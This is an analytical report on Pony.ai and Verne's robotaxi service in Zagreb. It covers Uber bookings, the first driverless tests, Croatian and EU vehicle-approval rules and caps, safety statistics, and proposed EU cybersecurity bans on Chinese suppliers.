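Uber customers request an ordinary UberX or Comfort ride, and the app may offer them a robotaxi if one is available, with instructions for starting and ending the trip. The app has no separate button for robotaxis. Matanović (2026), in *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*, writes that it is not yet clear whether people in Zagreb will prefer a human or an algorithm. Uber can now measure this by counting how many customers decline the offer. That count would be better evidence of demand than ratings from people who joined a waiting list to try a robotaxi.

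The service on Uber covered key areas of the city, including the centre. Popa noted that the companies gave no fleet size and no date for removing the operator from the driver's seat.

Verne counted more than 5,000 rides from April to mid-October, according to *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*, a report by Mrazović (2026) for the Croatian news agency Hina. That is about 27 rides a day for the whole fleet, or fewer than three per car if Verne had ten cars. The average includes the four months before Uber joined, so the cars may have been busier in the autumn.

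### The first rides without an operator

The driverless tests take place on a 22-kilometre route between the airport and Verne's headquarters in Buzin, a business district in the south of Zagreb. Verne's staff watch the car remotely.

The companies' announcement of the test rides, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*, mentions only invited passengers, and the Slovenian magazine Avto-magazin's *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026) also described the passengers as invited. Matanović (2026), in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*, wrote that the rides were not commercial and that nobody could order one through Verne's app or Uber's. Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (2026) reported the same. Popa wrote that passengers booked through the Uber app, but probably confused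 these tests with the rides that Uber had been selling since August, which had an operator on board.

A fixed route is easier to automate than a taxi service because the engineers can study every junction in advance and the car never has to find a place to stop outside an unfamiliar address. The tests show that Pony.ai and Verne trust the system on this route, but they do not yet show that it can take customers anywhere in the service area.

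### Progress since September

Pony.ai and Verne wanted to extend the driverless routes to the whole service area over the following months. In October Verne told Hina that it planned to open more than 100 kilometres of driverless routes across Zagreb, at first only for its own employees. It wants to offer driverless rides to everyone in the city in 2027, with a fleet of 30 cars.

Thirty cars would be three times Verne's spring fleet, but far fewer than the 400 or so that Zagreb would get if the 2,000 were split equally among the cities. Either the other cities will receive far more cars than Zagreb, or the plan will take several years.

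Verne arranged a demonstration ride without an operator from its office to the airport for a reporter and a photographer from Hina. Mrazović reported that the car obeyed signs and traffic lights, handled crossings and junctions, and never braked suddenly. Uber's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in the project, also took a driverless ride and was delighted, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Prvi čovjek Ubera oduševljen vožnjom robotaksijem bez vozača u Zagrebu* (2026).

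Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Hina how the company had prepared the system for Zagreb. Its map contains every traffic sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle path and tram track. The car takes account of the weather and road closures when it chooses a route, and it will not set off until all the doors are shut and the seat belt is fastened. Verne currently limits the car to 80 kilometres an hour, although it can reach 130.

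Verne has removed the Arcfox's front passenger seat to make more room in the back, where passengers have a large screen. The car must keep its steering wheel and pedals. Cindrić said there is not yet a regulatory basis for Verne's two-seater, which has neither. By switching to the Arcfox, Verne therefore avoided a legal problem as well as a delay.

Cindrić also said that Verne relies on outside driving systems because it expects them all to become more or less the same. It would rather work on what passengers do during the ride, such as watching films. If he is right, Verne could eventually replace Pony.ai with another supplier fairly easily. For now, few companies can supply a system that drives without an operator, and Verne's fleet uses only Pony.ai's.

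Verne may fund its expansion through a new investment round, which Pejković expects to be much larger than the last. He said its existing investors include the Korean carmaker Kia, Saudi Arabia's investment fund and Uber, which in March had only intended to invest.

### What Croatian law requires

Croatia prepared for driverless taxis by amending two laws at the end of 2024. The Road Transport Act has covered commercial passenger transport in automated vehicles since 5 December 2024, according to the consolidated text in Narodne novine's *Zakon o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (2018). The Road Safety Act sets the conditions for using fully automated vehicles on the roads, including during tests.

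The government's bill for the Road Safety Act, published by Hrvatski sabor (2024), the Croatian parliament, allows tests only on roads in an area approved by the body that manages them, and sets extra conditions for vehicles that leave that area. This explains why the September tests began on a single route, since each extension may need that body's agreement.

The Interior Ministry (Ministarstvo unutarnjih poslova) writes many of the detailed rules. *Pravilnik o izmjenama i dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim uvjetima vozila*, a draft on the government's consultation site e-Savjetovanja, requires a fully automated vehicle to choose its lane, direction and speed so that it drives safely within a defined area. The ministry's *Pravilnik o dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim pregledima vozila na cesti* requires manufacturers to design such vehicles so that inspectors can check them at the roadside.

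Under the interior ministry's 2024 proposal, cameras would film how the car behaves on the road, but the car would store the footage only when something triggered its event data recorder, a device that saves data from around the time of a crash. *Interior Ministry Prepares for Rimac Autonomous Vehicles* (Simmonds, 2024) described the proposal when Verne still planned to use its own car. The limit probably applies only to recordings meant for accident investigators, with the system's other recordings covered by general privacy law. If it applied to every camera on a robotaxi, Pony.ai could keep very few street images from Zagreb.

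#### Who approved the tests

Pony.ai and Verne have not named the authority that approved the driverless rides. Their announcement refers only to Croatian regulations and "the approvals required" for tests with passengers. *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* (Sia, 2026) reported that the companies said they had obtained every required approval.

Several bodies were probably involved in the approval. The airport is in Velika Gorica, a separate town south of Zagreb, so the route crosses the city boundary, and the managers of the roads on both sides would have had to approve the test area. This does not establish who assessed the driving system itself, which matters more for safety than who approved the use of the roads.

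#### Zagreb's draft decision

Selling driverless rides requires more than a test permit. Under the Road Transport Act, the local authority must first regulate how such vehicles may use its streets and then approve the service in its area, according to Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!*.

In early December, Zagreb, led by Mayor Tomislav Tomašević, took the first of these steps by proposing to let fully automated vehicles drive wherever motor vehicles are allowed. Antunović (2026), in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*, reported that the draft excludes no roads or districts. According to tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026), the draft also sets no maximum number of vehicles and no starting date for commercial rides, and it would apply to every operator, not just Verne.

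The draft is favourable to Verne. Zagreb could have excluded certain streets to keep cars from filming barracks, or limited the fleet so that a thousand robotaxis could not stop at once. It might still attach such conditions when it approves a particular service. Since the draft covers only Zagreb's own streets, paid driverless trips to the airport would probably also need Velika Gorica's approval.

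### EU type approval and the cap

Permission to run a taxi service is separate from approval of the vehicle. Regulation 2018/858 is the EU's general law on vehicle approval. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type to the approval authority of one member state, which has it tested against EU requirements. If the authority issues an EU type approval, the manufacturer can sell identical vehicles in every member state without repeating the tests.

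The rules in this system were long written for cars with drivers. A 2019 law, Regulation 2019/2144, added a category for fully automated vehicles, which it defines as vehicles designed and constructed to move autonomously without any driver supervision. In 2022 the European Commission set the technical requirements for their driving systems in Regulation 2022/1426. This regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, as well as automated parking. It applies to a robotaxi in Zagreb even if the car has a steering wheel, because it also covers "dual mode" vehicles that a person can drive.

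For now, manufacturers can get EU approval for fully automated cars only through the small-series procedure, which the EU created for vehicles built in low numbers. Regulation 2018/858 limits the procedure to 1,500 new passenger cars of each type a year across the EU. Popa gave the same figure in September 2026, so the EU had not raised it by then.

A member state can also approve a small series under its own technical requirements, up to 250 passenger cars of each type a year. The approval is valid only in that country unless other member states accept it.

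| Permission | Who gives it | Where it is valid | Limit on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless tests in Croatia | Road managers approve the area; the companies have not named the other authorities | The approved roads | Not published |
| National small-series approval | One country's approval authority | That country, and any that accept it | 250 of a type a year |
| EU small-series approval | One country's approval authority | The whole EU | 1,500 of a type a year |
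| Driverless taxi service in Zagreb | The city | Zagreb | None in the draft street rules |

#### Why permission stops at the border

Verne's driverless cars may not enter Slovenia, about half an hour away, because Slovenia has not agreed to Croatia's tests and Croatian road managers cannot open Slovenian roads to them.

International traffic law has the same limit. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in 2022 treats this requirement as met while an automated driving system is in control, as long as the system complies with the country's technical rules and traffic laws. But the amendment applies only within the country whose rules the system meets, so a driverless car that is legal in Croatia can still fail to meet the driver requirement in a neighbouring country.

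EU type approval would solve only part of this problem. Slovenia would have to accept the vehicle as technically sound, but Regulation 2022/1426 lets member states regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic and local transport, and they do not have to set aside any area for these vehicles. A country that distrusts Chinese software could decline to open its streets even to a certified car. Verne would also need a taxi licence in each new place, like any taxi company.

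### What the cap means for 2,000 cars

The cap would slow Pony.ai and Uber's plan but not prevent it. If Pony.ai got EU approval for the Arcfox at the start of a year and all 2,000 cars went to EU cities, the partners could register 1,500 in the first year and the other 500 in the second.

They would need fewer EU approvals than that, because London and Manchester are outside the EU. If each of the five cities received 400 cars, the EU would get 1,200 at most, which is within one year's limit of 1,500. Pony.ai's Toyota and GAC models would also each have their own limit. But if Bolt or another customer ordered the same Arcfox, its cars would count towards the Arcfox limit.

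National approval would be a tighter constraint. At 250 cars a year, Zagreb would need two years to reach 400. Three cities in three EU countries could add a total of 750 cars a year, so they would also need two years to reach 1,200.

None of these limits affects Verne yet, because the 30 cars it plans for 2027 are 2% of the EU allowance. The cap matters more to investors and carmakers. A factory line for a single robotaxi model needs large orders to keep costs down, and a manufacturer that can sell at most 1,500 cars a year in the EU has less reason to build a European version. The cap would also force the kind of gradual build-up that Tiancheng Lou described in August.

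### The June declaration and the UN rules

The June 2026 declaration on cross-border tests was an attempt to reduce the differences between national rules. Transport ministers from countries including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden signed it. China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026) reported 17 signatories, while other coverage reported 18.

The headline overstates the declaration, which is a political commitment and does not change any law. If the countries keep to it, a developer could use results from one country when applying in another, and test on routes that cross a border. The declaration does not raise the cap or allow anyone to sell driverless rides.

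Hervé de Tréglodé, a French expert on autonomous vehicles, told the newspaper that Europe's well-developed public transport and its regulations, such as the requirement for a safety driver, had held up progress. He complained that European projects tend to stop after six months of tests, while American and Chinese companies remove the driver in one neighbourhood and then start selling rides. The Zagreb project has come closer to the American and Chinese approach than most European projects. It continued after the tests, but Verne began selling rides before it removed the operator and still cannot sell driverless rides.

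June was also the target date for the first UN regulation on automated driving systems. The UN forum that wrote the rules on cybersecurity and software updates had been preparing it for several years. The draft requires a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities would audit the company, test the vehicle and monitor how it performs in use.

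A new UN regulation takes at least six months to come into force after the UN notifies the countries concerned, so it could not have governed the September tests in Zagreb. It could help Pony.ai later, because countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals under it. The EU would still have to change its own cap, and each country would keep control over its roads.

### The safety evidence

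Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to show how its system handles ordinary traffic, critical situations, technical failures and the edge of its permitted area. The manufacturer may use simulations if it can show that they are realistic. The authority audits the company's safety procedures and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious safety problems.

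The regulation also suggests a target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation. The manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the result is comparably safe.

Counting deaths in Zagreb could not show whether the system meets this target. At an assumed average speed of 25 kilometres an hour, the fleet's first 200,000 kilometres took about 8,000 hours, nearly all of them with an operator on board. A system that just met the target would cause 0.0008 deaths on average in that time. A system a hundred times more dangerous would cause 0.08, and would still have a 92% chance of causing none.

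Pony.ai's worldwide record is longer, but still too short to show that its cars meet the target. The company says they have covered more than 40 million kilometres without an operator, which would take 1.6 million hours at the same speed. Even a system five times more dangerous than the target would have about a 45% chance of driving that far without a death. Ruling out a rate above the target with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours, or 750 million kilometres, without a death. The software has also changed many times over that distance, and almost all the driverless kilometres were on Chinese streets.

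Authorities therefore have to rely on audits, tests and simulations, and on less serious but more frequent events. The Zagreb record could be useful here. Over 200,000 kilometres, the inadequate system in Lou's example would have had about 200 accidents, or would have needed an operator to prevent them.

Pony.ai and Verne's September announcement again leaves out how often the operators took over and why, though the companies must know both. It gives the distance, the number of rides and an average passenger rating of 4.7 out of 5, and cites the system's performance in China.

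When Pony.ai tested in California, it had to report its collisions and the times its safety drivers took over, and the state published the reports. Similar reports from Zagreb would let outsiders see whether takeovers became rarer before Verne removed the operator. They would also give the city better evidence than a demonstration ride when it decides whether to approve the paid service.

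## October to December 2026: proposals to restrict Chinese suppliers

Even if Zagreb approves paid rides without an operator, the EU could later bar Verne from using Pony.ai's software or BAIC's cars. The European Commission proposed such powers on 20 January 2026 in a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which governs the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and cybersecurity certificates. The original draft would have let the Commission name a country as a cybersecurity risk and treat every supplier from it as high-risk.

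In late November EU governments reportedly agreed to drop that part. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing the news site Politico, attributed this to fear of Chinese trade retaliation. The governments still want the EU to be able to ban individual companies' equipment, so Pony.ai and BAIC could still face bans. But an EU ban on all Chinese driving software, like the American one, has become much less likely.

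### How the EU would ban a supplier

The revision (CSA2) deals with what lawyers call non-technical risks. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* explains that these come from dependence on a supplier or from someone's influence over it, and not only from flaws in code or hardware. *Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, divides the Commission's original procedure into five steps.

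| Step | Who acts | Connected vehicles in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the risks in a supply chain | NIS Cooperation Group, if the Commission or at least three member states ask | Assessment published in February |
| 2. Designate a country as a "serious and structural" risk | Commission | Governments reportedly want to delete this step |
| 3. Identify the "key ICT assets" that need protection | Commission | Cannot start until the law is in force |
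| 4. List the high-risk suppliers | Commission | Cannot start until the law is in force |
| 5. Ban their components from those assets, or order milder measures | Commission | Cannot start until the law is in force |

The group would have six months to carry out an assessment, according to Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT supply chain*. The group has already examined connected and automated vehicles, and Freshfields takes this as a sign that they could be among the Commission's first targets.

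IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that, in the second step, the Commission would consider whether a country harbours known attackers, makes companies disclose software flaws, and lacks independent or democratic controls. A company would then count as high-risk if it was established in that country or controlled by its government, companies or citizens. Pony.ai could not have avoided this label by working through its Luxembourg subsidiary.

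An asset is key if it performs an essential and sensitive function, if its failure could cause serious disruption or a data leak, or if it depends on a few suppliers. The software that steers and brakes a robotaxi performs a sensitive function, and few companies can supply it, but it is doubtful that a service with ten taxis is essential.

The Commission would impose each ban through an implementing act, a detailed rule that it can issue under an existing law without a new vote in Parliament. A committee of member-state representatives would vote on the ban and could block it with a large enough majority. Before imposing a ban, the Commission would have to consider the economic effects and whether other suppliers were available. It would also have to review the ban at least every three years. These terms are in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament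 and of the Council* (2026).

#### The emergency route

The draft also contains a shorter procedure aimed at a single company. If the Commission has "sufficient reason" to think that a foreign supplier's components pose a significant risk to economic or social activities in at least three member states, it can propose a ban without designating a country or listing key assets. It must consult the member states and normally hear the supplier first. The ban would also cover every company that the supplier controls.

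This procedure never depended on naming a country, so it is the best guide to how the EU might proceed if the second step is dropped. It would be hard to use against Pony.ai today, because the company has robotaxis in only two EU countries, Croatia and Luxembourg, and carries paying passengers in just one. If Pony.ai and Uber carry out their plan for 2,000 cars, the company could easily reach a third country.

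#### Exemptions and fines

Suppliers from a designated country could apply for an exemption. They would have to present clear evidence of safeguards that rule out interference by their government, and the Commission would decide within nine months. It could attach conditions such as regular outside audits. Pony.ai might offer to store data in Europe and have its updates signed there, but it would struggle to prove that interference is impossible.

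National authorities would enforce the bans. They could inspect companies, demand a list of the software in their systems, order them to stop using it, and fine them up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. An order to stop would hurt Verne far more than a fine. Its first 5,000 rides would have brought in about €10,000 at the launch fare, and 7% of that is €700.

### Which companies a ban would bind

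*Cybersecurity Act 2*, an official summary from the European Parliament, gives the number of critical sectors as 18. These are the sectors that the NIS 2 Directive already regulates, including transport. A ban would apply to companies and public bodies in these sectors, so private motorists could keep driving Chinese cars.

It is unclear whether Verne would be among those companies. For road transport, the directive lists traffic authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, which apply information technology to vehicles, roads and their users, but it does not list taxi companies. A centrally managed fleet of robotaxis could reasonably count as an intelligent transport system, but lawyers could also argue that Verne is just a taxi company that uses self-driving cars.

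The directive also covers vehicle manufacturers, so Verne might come under it once it builds its own two-seater. Most of the directive's rules apply only to medium-sized and large companies, and the Commission could limit a ban to companies of a certain size.

The law more clearly covers Stellantis, a large manufacturer that plans to put Pony.ai's system in a Peugeot van. Its sales are roughly €150 billion a year, so the maximum fine would be more than €10 billion. A ban might therefore end Pony.ai's work with Stellantis even if Verne could legally continue.

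### Where the negotiations stand

The Council, which represents the governments, and the European Parliament must both agree to the revision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) predicted in February that they would adopt it in late 2026 or, more likely, in 2027. By September, Freshfields expected negotiations between the two to start in early 2027 at the earliest.

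Several governments objected to the automatic link between a company's home country and its status. They wanted assessments based on evidence, clearer definitions and more say in politically sensitive decisions. Some also considered the grounds for emergency action too vague. Security has traditionally been a national responsibility, and IAPP questioned how the Commission's new power would fit with that.

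Kitson (2026) reported on 3 December, in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, that regulators would now focus on individual companies. They would include the risks from countries outside the EU in broader assessments of each sector, without singling out a country. It is not yet clear what would make a company count as high-risk. The criteria in the EU's January toolbox, such as state ownership and exposure to government pressure, are an obvious starting point, and BAIC would do badly on them.

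Parliament has no position yet. Its industry committee is responsible for the proposal, and Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member, is leading the work. Parliament could try to restore the power to name countries. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, regrets its removal and argued that the EU could lose geopolitical influence if it would not name its high-risk adversaries.

China opposed the draft from the start. At a World Trade Organization meeting on 4 June, it said the provisions on risky countries and suppliers broke trade rules and asked the EU to delete or substantially change them (Global Times, *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026). China's trade promotion council repeated the complaint in July and asked for rules based on how a technology performs (Xinhua, *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, 2026). In December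 the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the governments' change of course, though the plan still includes bans on individual companies.

European carmakers have said little in public about the revision. The German carmakers' association had earlier asked for an exemption for simple driver aids if the EU copied the American rule. Many European manufacturers buy Chinese parts and sell cars in China, so they could lose both suppliers and customers in a dispute. Freshfields warns that a ban could reach a component several levels down the supply chain, even in a product from a trusted company. A carmaker would then have to trace the origin of the chips and software in the parts it buys.

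### The questions about BYD

On 4 November, 14 members of the European Parliament, led by François Kalfon of France, sent the Commission written questions about BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars. *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says they asked for ENISA to assess the threat from BYD's cars and for the EU to consider listing the company as a high-risk supplier.

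They also asked whether the Commission intended to keep Chinese vehicles away from sensitive infrastructure and exclude BYD from public contracts. Neither measure would stop imports or prevent private customers from buying a BYD.

The same day, Kalfon wrote to the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, asking for national measures against spying by Chinese connected cars. Kalfon's website mentioned eight fellow members, according to Anadolu Agency's *Avrupa Parlamentosu üyelerinden BYD marka otomobillere güvenlik gerekçesiyle kısıtlama çağrısı*. The higher figure may include members who signed later.

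Kalfon argued that France and the EU should not wait for a proven case of spying before protecting strategic sites. The questions cited China's intelligence law and the Norwegian soldiers' rental cars, although nobody has shown that those recordings left the cars.

BYD replied that nobody in China could remotely access the data from its European cars, whether in the cloud or in the vehicle. This promise is clearer than any Pony.ai has made about Zagreb. But it concerns data, and the EU's experts were more worried about someone tampering with a car through an update.

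The Commission usually has six weeks to answer such questions, so its reply is due in mid-December. Its answer about BYD will not settle the case of Pony.ai, because Pony.ai's software drives the car, whereas BYD sells cars for people to drive. The members' choice of BYD also suggests a weakness in judging suppliers one by one, because a famous brand attracts attention sooner than a small supplier with more control over the vehicle.

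### National restrictions

Poland and Britain have restricted Chinese-made vehicles' access to military sites, according to Kalfon. The British restrictions may be rules at particular sites, since Syrytczyk found no national policy. Austria's army announced a similar plan in November. In October the US military banned BYD cars from Kadena Air Base in Japan, calling the risk "unacceptable" without explaining what it was. France had taken no comparable step, according to Kalfon.

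These measures restrict where a car may go, not who may sell it. The Commission's draft leaves room for national action on security, so a government could go further. Poland, for example, could keep Pony.ai's software off its roads while Croatia allowed it. Such differences between countries may be a bigger problem than a slow procedure in Brussels for a company that hopes to run one fleet model across Europe.

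### Rules on European content

The EU is also trying to favour products made in Europe. In September the Commission proposed rules for public tenders that could increase the European content of winning bids. A second proposal, the Industrial Accelerator Act, would restrict foreign companies' investments in the EU and their access to public contracts, according to Xinhua. Euronews' *European Parliament's report tightens investment conditions in the EU* (2026) reported that Parliament was meanwhile working on tougher investment terms.

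These proposals would have little effect on the current Zagreb service. Verne is a private company that chooses its own cars, so tender rules do not apply to its purchases. The rules could apply if the city paid for robotaxis as part of its public transport. The Chinese Arcfox would then be at a disadvantage.

Local content is also a poor measure of security. BYD could still compete for public contracts because it has a factory in Hungary, but making a car there does not change who writes its software. A Peugeot van with Pony.ai's system might have a high share of European parts and still get its software updates from Pony.ai. Local-content rules could help European factories and encourage foreign carmakers to build in Europe, but they would not address the security gap that the EU's experts identified.

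### What happened with 5G

*The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) traces the revision back to 2020, when the EU published a toolbox for the security of 5G mobile networks. The toolbox advised governments to restrict high-risk suppliers, which most people took to mean the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The advice was voluntary, and governments followed it at very different speeds.

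Sweden barred both companies from its 5G networks in 2020. Germany's operators agreed with the government only in 2024 to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks by the end of 2026, and they have until 2029 to remove some of the others. In June 2023 the Commission counted only ten member states that had used their powers to restrict or exclude risky suppliers.

The differences were partly due to cost. A ban would cost much more for an operator that had already built its network with Huawei equipment than for one that had yet to choose a supplier. Governments also judged the threat differently and had different trade interests in China. As a result, some EU countries rejected equipment that others treated as ordinary.

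The Commission's draft would make the advice on mobile networks mandatory. Once the Commission listed a supplier, operators would have at most 36 months to remove its components from key parts of their networks. In October the heads of 17 European telecoms companies warned that this could use up money they needed for 5G and 6G and disrupt services, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The companies would have to pay for installation and testing as well as new equipment.

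Robotaxis could follow the same course. The EU has again begun with voluntary advice, and Croatia and Luxembourg have let Pony.ai in while other governments have yet to decide. But the EU has started writing a binding law much earlier this time, while Verne has about ten cars rather than a national network.

### What a ban would mean in Zagreb

Verne would have to withdraw the banned technology between late 2029 and late 2031 if the EU adopts the revision in late 2027, the Commission takes a year to identify key assets in vehicles and list suppliers, and companies then have one to three years to comply. The 36-month limit applies only to mobile networks, so the Commission could set a shorter or longer period for cars.

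The effect would depend on which supplier the Commission listed. The table shows the case in which the ban applies to Verne and covers driving systems and vehicle controls.

| Listed supplier | What Verne would lose | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | The driving system, and with it the cars' use as robotaxis | Another company's system, probably in another car |
| BAIC | The Arcfox, with Pony.ai's equipment inside | Pony.ai's system in a Toyota or a Peugeot van |
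| Both | The whole fleet | A system from Waymo, Wayve or Mobileye in a car from another manufacturer |

#### If the EU listed Pony.ai

The draft bans using a listed supplier's components as well as installing them, so Verne would have to stop running cars it already owned. In this respect it is stricter than the American rule, which concentrates on imports and sales.

Under the assumptions used earlier, a €60,000 car that lasts five years loses €12,000 in value each year. If Verne bought 30 cars one year before the listing and had three years to comply, the cars would be four years old at the deadline and Verne would write off €360,000. With one year to comply, it would write off about €1.1 million. For 400 cars, the losses would be €4.8 million and €14.4 million respectively. Verne might recover part of this by selling the cars for ordinary use.

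Safety during the transition could be a greater problem. The cars need software updates to correct faults, and only Pony.ai can write those updates. If the EU stopped updates immediately but let the cars keep running, known faults would remain. Allowing updates until the transition ended would let a supplier the EU distrusted keep its access to the cars for years. The EU could require an independent check of every update, or order the cars off the road sooner.

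#### If the EU listed BAIC

BAIC is state-owned, which makes it the more obvious candidate for restriction under a test based on ownership, although it does not write the driving software. A ban on BAIC under the emergency procedure would also cover the subsidiary that makes the Arcfox.

Verne could keep working with Pony.ai in this case. Pony.ai already has a Toyota model, and Stellantis is testing its van in Luxembourg. The third Gen-7 model would be risky because its maker, GAC, is also a Chinese state-owned company. A new car would have different brakes, dimensions and sensor positions, so Pony.ai would have to adapt its system and the authorities would have to approve it again.

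This outcome would also leave most of the risk in place. The EU would have removed BAIC's possible connection to the car, but Pony.ai would still be sending the car new driving software.

#### Other driving systems

Verne originally chose Mobileye and might choose it again. Waymo has the most experience of driving without an operator, but it runs its own service in several cities and may not want to supply Verne. Wayve still has someone behind the wheel on its passenger rides in London, so Verne would probably have to keep paying for operators if it chose Wayve today.

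A new supplier would also need time for testing, which in Zagreb began about ten months before the first driverless rides. Switching may be easier by 2030 if driving systems become as similar as Cindrić expects. Until then, Verne could reduce its risk by testing a second system before it has to.

### The case against restrictions

The cost of replacing Zagreb's 30 cars is a weak argument against restrictions, because it is small compared with the cost of rebuilding a mobile network. Losing the Chinese suppliers would do more harm. With fewer companies to choose from, prices would probably rise and some smaller cities might get no robotaxis for years.

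Retaliation is a more serious concern, as the governments' retreat in November shows. China can restrict exports of parts that European carmakers need, or make it harder for European companies to do business in China. Such measures could cost far more than a robotaxi service is worth, and would hurt companies that have nothing to do with it. However, if the threat of retaliation is enough to change a security law, Beijing has reason to use it again. Introducing restrictions gradually, starting with the few systems that can control a vehicle, would give China less to retaliate against.

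Opponents can also point out that nobody has caught Pony.ai or BAIC misusing a car. Kalfon's call to act before the first case of misuse better justifies a parking rule at a barracks than a ban that could close a business. The EU would have a stronger argument for a ban if it could show that a company had refused an inspection or concealed a remote connection.

China's most principled complaint is that the original draft judged companies by their home country. Apart from the narrow exemption, it would have treated a Chinese supplier with excellent security the same as one with poor security. But a supplier's home country is relevant to the risk of government pressure, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

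Judging companies individually is fairer, but it takes more work and information. The Commission would first have to establish who controls Pony.ai's updates. Under the draft, if a supplier does not answer questions about its ownership, the Commission may assume the worst. The EU could apply the same principle to questions about remote access.

The draft also allows milder measures, including technical safeguards, where a full ban would be disproportionate. For a fleet the size of Verne's, the EU could require a European party to co-sign updates and outside inspectors to check data access. Pony.ai would keep its customer if it accepted these terms. If it refused, or if the checks proved impossible, the Commission would have a better reason for a ban than where the company is headquartered.
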